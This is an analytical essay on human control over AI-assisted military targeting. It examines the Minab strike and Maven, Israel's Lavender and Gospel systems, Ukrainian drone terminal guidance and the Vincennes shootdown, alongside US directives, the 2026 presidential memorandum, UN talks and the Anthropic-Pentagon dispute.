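The earliest explanation is human error and old data. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and software that compares satellite images could have spotted the new walls. Human reviewers normally review such targets in the last day or two before a strike and can ask for that comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

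In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg another explanation, which Torpey summarises. They said some people at CENTCOM relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why they thought it would. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These features are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the software was at fault, because a company might add them whatever had caused the strike.

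The last explanation, almost the reverse of the one before it, is that people overrode correct warnings from the software. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who said that databases did contain warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to these sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

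Both explanations could be true, but of different people. The commanders may have dismissed a warning in one program, and the staff using Maven may then have seen a record with no warning and assumed that somebody had checked it. A log showing whether the warning for this site ever reached Maven, and who cleared it, would largely settle the question. The remedy depends on the answer, because better alarms and training would help staff who wrongly expected Maven to warn them but would not stop a commander who had seen the warning and decided to go ahead.

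The US military also had few people left whose job was to object. Torpey reports that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of any such team looked at the Minab site before the launch. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same error. He worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

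The damage assessment for this strike stopped early. US forces normally assess a notable strike in three phases. Cohen's sources say the first two were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility, but nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the relevant intelligence, by early July. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. CENTCOM received that investigation's findings in April and restricted access to them. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final public account more than 120 days after the strike. In July, Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how analysts report doubts about a target and why this one stayed on the list. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until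 after the midterm elections. The elections were held on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

The public account of the Minab strike depends heavily on anonymous officials, many of them from institutions that could be blamed for it. Officials at an agency that supplied old data might prefer to blame operators for trusting Maven too much, while officials at a command that ignored warnings might prefer to blame the agency's data. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this is compatible with all of the competing explanations.

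### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The claim that human approval has become a formality comes mainly from Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023. One Israeli system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military's general staff, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, a new system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked about half of them.

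In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a manual check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army nevertheless approved its use for choosing targets. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

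One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would catch very few of these errors, since most people wrongly marked as fighters would presumably also be men. These figures refer to people listed, not people killed.

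The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

Some researchers also thought early press reports made the machines sound too independent. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), written two months before the Lavender story, Tal Mimran, Magdalena Pacholska and colleagues treated Gospel as a decision-support tool whose recommendations go to human analysts.

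These objections don't fully answer the officers' account, because the officers were describing what people did, while the military was mainly describing what the software is and what its rules require. People can use a database as a kill list, and a rule that analysts must examine every target doesn't prevent 20-second examinations. But six anonymous officers can't establish how common the practice was across a large army over many months. They may have worked in the same units, and people troubled by what they saw are more likely to talk to a journalist. Logged review times would answer the question, but Israel has not published any.

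The officers also said that scrutiny depended on the target's rank. Commanders didn't think a junior militant was worth much time, and they accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one and more than 100 in a strike on some senior enemy commanders. People chose the score at which a name became a target, the number of bystanders who could die and the amount of checking required. Under Nathan Wood's argument for control in advance, such choices would count as human control, though of a reckless kind if the account is accurate. The senior officers who wrote the rules still controlled the campaign, even though the reviewer had lost control of individual attacks.

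### Drones that finish the attack by themselves

In Ukraine, people are giving up control of the last part of an attack for a different reason. Both sides use large numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer by live video. Jammers break the radio link, often close to the target, where defenders have placed them. Hills and trees can also block the signal as the drone descends. A pilot may fly ten kilometres without trouble and lose the picture in the last few hundred metres.

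Terminal guidance is a response to this. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. Software on the drone then keeps the vehicle in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the software doesn't have to.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for one target might now need one or two, so an army short of pilots could hit the same targets with far fewer flights. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit with a 15 per cent hit rate needs ten drones for an 80 per cent chance of at least one hit, and a unit with a 75 per cent hit rate needs two.

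The estimates are weaker evidence than a controlled trial because they don't separate the effect of the software from pilot skill, jamming strength or target type. Developers also have an interest in reporting good results, and jammers, decoys and software have changed since early 2025. But even if the true improvement were half as large, commanders would still want the software.

Jamming favours weapons that don't need a radio link, but such weapons need not be autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which gives the pilot a clear picture until impact and can't be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Still, its wide use suggests that the armies wanted to get around jamming and had no particular wish to remove the pilot. If cables or better radios overcame jamming cheaply, one of the strongest reasons for terminal guidance would weaken.

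With terminal guidance, a human still selects the target but may lose the chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In Scharre's Kosovo example, the crew recognised a church 12 seconds before impact. A pilot whose link had failed at 500 metres could not have steered away from it. Although the target itself is unlikely to change in 18 seconds, a crew could climb out of a tank in that time, or a better picture could show that the supposed tank is a tractor.

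Some developers want drones that also search for targets and choose among them. When Bondar wrote, Ukraine's systems were mostly automating separate tasks such as navigation and target recognition, and people still decided whether to attack. Moving from following a marked vehicle to choosing one is partly a software change, so an outside observer would find it hard to detect. Some of the people who build these systems worry even about the present arrangement. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

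### The Vincennes

People can misread correct data from a machine as well as follow a mistaken one. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. The system's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and some believed they had picked up the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter.

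The US Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret whatever they see as evidence of one. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Aegis displayed numbers but gave no verdict that the aircraft was an airliner, so the common description of this case as people overriding a correct machine is slightly too simple. The large screens didn't show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. Peter Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), uses the case to argue the opposite, that the crew trusted the computer too much, because its symbol for the aircraft marked it as an assumed enemy and nobody challenged that. Both interpretations can be partly right, since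 the crew accepted a label that reflected a standing assumption and missed measurements that contradicted it.

Minab looks similar, if the reports of bypassed warnings are correct, because people under pressure acted on an older assumption when accurate information was in the computers. But the captain of the *Vincennes* had only minutes and believed his ship was about to be hit, while the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years. The urgency in Minab came from the planned size of the opening assault rather than from anything the target was doing.

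### Where the cases belong in the typology

The cases do not all fit neatly under human oversight when sorted by what people did, although the official labels would put them all there.

| Case | What the software did | What people did | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iran | Ranked targets and proposed weapons | Built the lists, set the pace, approved strikes | Centaur, with weak checks on the first day |
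| Lavender, by the officers' account | Chose which people to propose | Set thresholds; glanced at each name | Machine oversight for junior suspects |
| Lavender, by the military's account | Cross-referenced intelligence | Examined each target independently | Centaur |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Steered the drone after lock-on | Found and marked the target | Centaur until lock-on, then machine oversight if the link fails |
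| Aegis on the *Vincennes* | Tracked the aircraft correctly | Misread the data and fired | Centaur |

Lavender fits the machine column only in the sense that software effectively decided whom to attack. Sparrow and Henschke use "minotaur" to mean a machine that gives soldiers orders, and no one has reported that Lavender, Maven or the Ukrainian drones did this. These wars therefore provide evidence about machines displacing human judgement on targets, but very little about whether troops would obey a program that told them where to move.

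The *Vincennes* case shows that a centaur can fail through human error. The typology classifies cases by who was in charge and doesn't measure how well they did the job.

### Sceptical in the laboratory, compliant in the field

In experiments, soldiers ranging from West Point cadets to Israeli personnel have mostly been cautious about machine advice. Yet the officers who spoke about Lavender's use in Gaza described approving its suggestions almost automatically. The Minab strike is easier to reconcile with the experiments than Gaza is. The false information in Minab came from people, so the strike isn't a simple case of soldiers believing a machine's mistake.

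Tempo may explain the difference between experiments and war, since a participant in an experiment answers one question with no others waiting. The Iran campaign offers a rough test, because the daily number of strikes fell by about two-thirds after the first day. If a fast tempo causes careless review, mistakes per hundred targets should have fallen too. The comparison would have to be between similar targets, because the opening strikes relied on old lists of fixed sites, while later ones probably included more launchers and vehicles that crews had found that week.

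Quotas would have a similar effect even without an urgent threat. Some officers in Abraham's account recalled constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets. Orders that specify a number of targets, or reviewers who refuse fewer targets when their unit is behind, would support this explanation. A researcher could compare the same reviewer's refusals on days with the same workload but different demands for targets. If refusals fell only when superiors demanded more, the cause would be quotas rather than workload.

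A third possibility is that operators don't have the choice that participants in experiments have. The Israeli participants in *Black Box Warfare* could reject a strike because they had doubts. If an analyst's commanders in Gaza had already approved the list, fixed the acceptable number of civilian deaths and asked only for a check of the target's sex, the analyst had little left to decide and might have approved a name despite distrusting Lavender. Analysts reportedly scrutinised junior and senior targets differently, which favours this explanation, because people who simply believed the machine would have no reason to vary their checks by rank. To confirm it, an investigator would need the written rules and records from units that used the same software under stricter rules. Hiring more reviewers would ease the time pressure but wouldn't change much if the rules are the cause.

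Selective reporting could also create much of the contrast. Suppose software and analysts propose 13,400 targets, of which 500 are mistakes, and reviewers stop 400 of the mistakes. The force then attacks 13,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly. Reporters can find the sites of the 100 mistaken attacks, but nobody outside the headquarters sees the 400 rejected targets. The public would therefore learn only of the errors the reviewers missed, even though they caught four-fifths of them. Armed forces select in the other direction, by publicising the speed of their systems and the aircraft those systems saved.

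Only a sample that includes rejected targets can correct for this. An auditor with access to the logs could draw a few hundred proposed targets at random, both approved and rejected, and have a separate team judge each one using the information available at the time. If the original reviewers had rejected most of the bad targets and few of the good ones, the reported cases of rubber-stamping would be exceptions. If they had approved good and bad targets at nearly the same rate, human approval would have added almost nothing.

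## What states write into policy and law

Outsiders seldom see targeting logs, but they can read the rules that many armed forces publish and the positions that diplomats take. These texts show what a government will publicly permit, fund or forbid. Several of the best known, including the American policy on autonomous weapons, forbid less than people assume.

### The US directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office later rewrote the directive calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

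The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the directive's categories by the human's place in relation to the loop. The human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised weapons, and out of the loop for fully autonomous weapons.

Whether the directive counts a weapon as autonomous depends on who selects the target. A missile that steers itself towards a tank chosen by a pilot is semi-autonomous, and so, presumably, is a drone with the terminal guidance used in Ukraine. That drone would need a special review if a software update let it look for tanks by itself, because the directive treats an autonomous version of an older weapon as a new system.

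For that review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles from fast or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber capabilities, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

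US policy does not require a human in the loop. Contrary to a number of news reports, it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service. The policy calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which the Service says means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, a broader idea than manual control. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ from one weapon or situation to another.

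An officer who studies a map and recent intelligence, then sends an anti-tank weapon into an empty valley for an hour, has exercised judgment even though nobody will look at a tank before the weapon hits it. Nathan Wood defends this kind of advance control, and the directive contains similar safeguards. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input from an operator.

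It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. By 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) still found it "largely unforthcoming".

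The directive may also have restrained people more than its wording required. According to the former official, many people in the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners suspected the Pentagon of secretly stockpiling them. An engineer who wrongly thinks a design is forbidden will not propose it, so there will be no record of a refusal.

Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. If those reports become public, readers will learn more about American practice from them than from the directive. The reports may still leave gaps, because the directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

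### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have finished one without releasing it. The law requires it to notify congressional committees of a change within 30 days, but not the public.

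A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That describes a person on the loop more closely than one in it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that the Pentagon had already approved changes to its targeting doctrine in April, to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the quotation is accurate, it also describes a person on the loop, but it doesn't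 specify which actions, and could cover a program that only redirects a satellite camera.

Some in Congress want firmer rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process and the "appropriate levels" standard into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, records that investigators of recent strikes have lacked.

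Read literally, the supervision rule would ban weapons that no human supervises, which American policy now permits. It would also conflict with the main military reason for autonomy, which is that a drone can keep operating after its radio link fails, when nobody can supervise or stop it. The drafters probably did not intend a ban, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House version was less specific and gave the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

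### Software that advises or gives orders

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Most people take this to exclude software such as Maven, which helps officers choose targets but does not fire weapons. CNN reports that the law outside the directive makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they can use AI.

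In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover more, including a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones. The definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further human action, and such a program could meet that test even if each individual drone only follows instructions.

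This is persuasive for software that autonomously sends drones to attack. But Bondar and Mande say their definition would also cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This much broader version would include a program that schedules ammunition trucks. It might also include Lavender, which the narrower version would leave out because a human officer formally approves each attack. A regulator would have to choose between the two.

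A House draft proposes a more direct remedy. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are weaker than a review that can end in refusal, but these would at least apply to the software most involved in recent wars.

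Existing rules leave a wider gap for minotaur warfare, meaning software that commands soldiers. A program that orders a platoon out of its trench is not a weapon, and it might not recommend any use of force. The closest thing to a relevant rule is a definition in Trump's memorandum, which describes the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority. The revised directive is supposed to respect that chain. If "individuals" means people, software can't hold a place in it. But the drafters were probably thinking about private companies interfering with military operations, and an army could satisfy the definition by issuing the program's orders under an officer's name.

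### Britain, NATO and China

British policy uses the campaigners' term but qualifies it much as American policy does. The Ministry of Defence promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry's internal rules on AI refer to "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

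The terms control, involvement, oversight and judgment differ little in practice. Suppose a navy wants to send out a sea drone that will hunt landing ships on its own for two hours in a closed stretch of water. US officials could approve it after a review. British officials could also approve it if they decided that setting the area and the time limit was enough human involvement in that context. In both countries, approval depends on what officials consider appropriate, which the published wording doesn't specify.

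China instead defines the forbidden weapon very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. That year China also said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones.

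A weapon with all five features would be little use to an army, because it might attack its owners and nobody could switch it off. The sea drone would fall outside the definition if it had an off switch or a fixed list of targets. China could therefore support such a ban and still build the drone swarms that its military theorists expect will fight without human commanders in the loop around mid-century.

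### Human control of nuclear weapons

States have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to the 2022 commitments or the 2024 agreement.

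These are policy statements, which a later government can drop. The Senate's draft bill would go further by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

Requiring a human to make the decision still allows software to inform it. Suppose early-warning software reports incoming missiles with 97 per cent confidence and lists three responses, and a president picks one within minutes. This would satisfy Biden and Xi's agreement that a human should decide, even though the software supplied both the evidence and the choices. The American wording of 2022 is stronger because it also requires human involvement in informing the president, although a single analyst who confirms the software's report might be enough.

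Leaders have a selfish reason to keep these promises, since few would want to give away their most important power. This makes the pledges more credible than most, but weak evidence of whether leaders would give up authority they value less. This incentive is weakest for a government that fears an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond, the fear that led the Soviet Union to develop its "dead hand" system.

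### The UN weapons talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The experts' draft text set a standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combined "control", the campaigners' term, with "judgment", which CNAS (2023) describes as central to the American position at the UN. Like the British wording, the draft standard would have depended heavily on how each state viewed the context.

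The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could be seen less positively. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

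Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and blamed Russia for most of the obstruction over the years. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States opposes a ban and has argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and endanger fewer civilians. It has instead promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. About 30 countries have called for a complete ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a larger group wants a treaty that combines bans and limits.

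The talks work by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. The final text records what the most reluctant governments would accept, which makes it a poor measure of what most governments want. In a UN General Assembly vote in December 2024, by contrast, 166 states supported a resolution on further consultations about autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it.

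The reluctant states matter most for predicting how future wars will be fought, because they include several of those best able to build such weapons. The other states could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as many did for landmines, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States. Rejecting a binding rule is also more informative than endorsing human control in general terms. A government gains approval for the endorsement but risks criticism for the rejection, so it presumably rejects a rule to keep the option open, though that doesn't prove it will build the weapons.

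### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even if a government has not banned a use of AI, the company that makes the software might refuse to allow it. Anthropic tested this in early 2026.

Hegseth instructed the Pentagon on 9 January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. US forces reportedly used Claude inside Maven in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

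Courts have split over the designations. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

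A victory for Anthropic would protect it from punishment, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy software on Anthropic's terms. Government policy has also become less favorable to suppliers since the dispute began. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

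Google accepted a weaker arrangement. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, its contract for classified work allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google would struggle to enforce the restriction because "appropriate" is open to interpretation, as it is in a directive, and because the company might never learn how the Pentagon was using its models.

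The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove them but not a company's chief executive. The argument would be stronger if the law set clearer limits. Since US policy permits autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" includes the use that Anthropic refused.

So far, the dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse to take part but cannot set limits for an army that has other suppliers. Anthropic's conditions were also fairly narrow. They would have kept Claude out of weapons with no human in the loop, but would still have let officers use it to rank a thousand targets and generals ask it for a strategy.

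### What the texts allow

Set against the four outcomes, the texts have most to do with single weapons and very little with command.

| Text | Tactical decisions | Strategic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Permits centaurs, and autonomous weapons after review; no rule on software that orders soldiers | Not covered |
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Speeds up adoption of AI; assumes that people make up the chain of command | Same assumption; no limit on AI advice |
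| Senate draft bill | Would require supervision and a way to stop a system | Would forbid AI to decide on a nuclear launch |
| British policy | Permits whatever autonomy officials think suits the context | No specific limit |
| China's 2018 definition | Would forbid only weapons that nobody can stop | Not covered |
| Nuclear pledges | Not covered | Rule out singleton warfare for nuclear use; permit mosaic warfare |
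| UN draft | Would require judgment and control over weapons | Not covered |

No government in the table has forbidden an AI general outright. The most likely reason is that officials think the idea is too remote to need a rule, so the omission shouldn't be read as permission. The lack of rules on AI advice is harder to excuse, because armies already use advisory software every day.

### Budgets, staffing and practice

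Budgets can show a change of priorities before any rule changes. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 would give it about $54 billion, according to Bondar and Mande. That is 240 times as much, although Congress may grant less. The same request would cut the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic tests and to judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The armed services do much of the testing themselves, so testing would continue, but fewer independent people would check the results.

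The Pentagon is also setting up a headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The memo describes the command's mission mainly as building and sustaining large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities". Despite the command's name, these could be drones with human pilots, so neither the memo nor the budget shows which outcome the Pentagon is aiming for.

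Staffing plans would be better evidence of human control than written policy. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, a force that wanted 10,000 such drones in action at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. An army that bought the drones without recruiting the crews would have to ground some of the drones or let software do more of the work. It could let software do more without rewriting its policy if officials decided that a lower level of human judgment had become appropriate.
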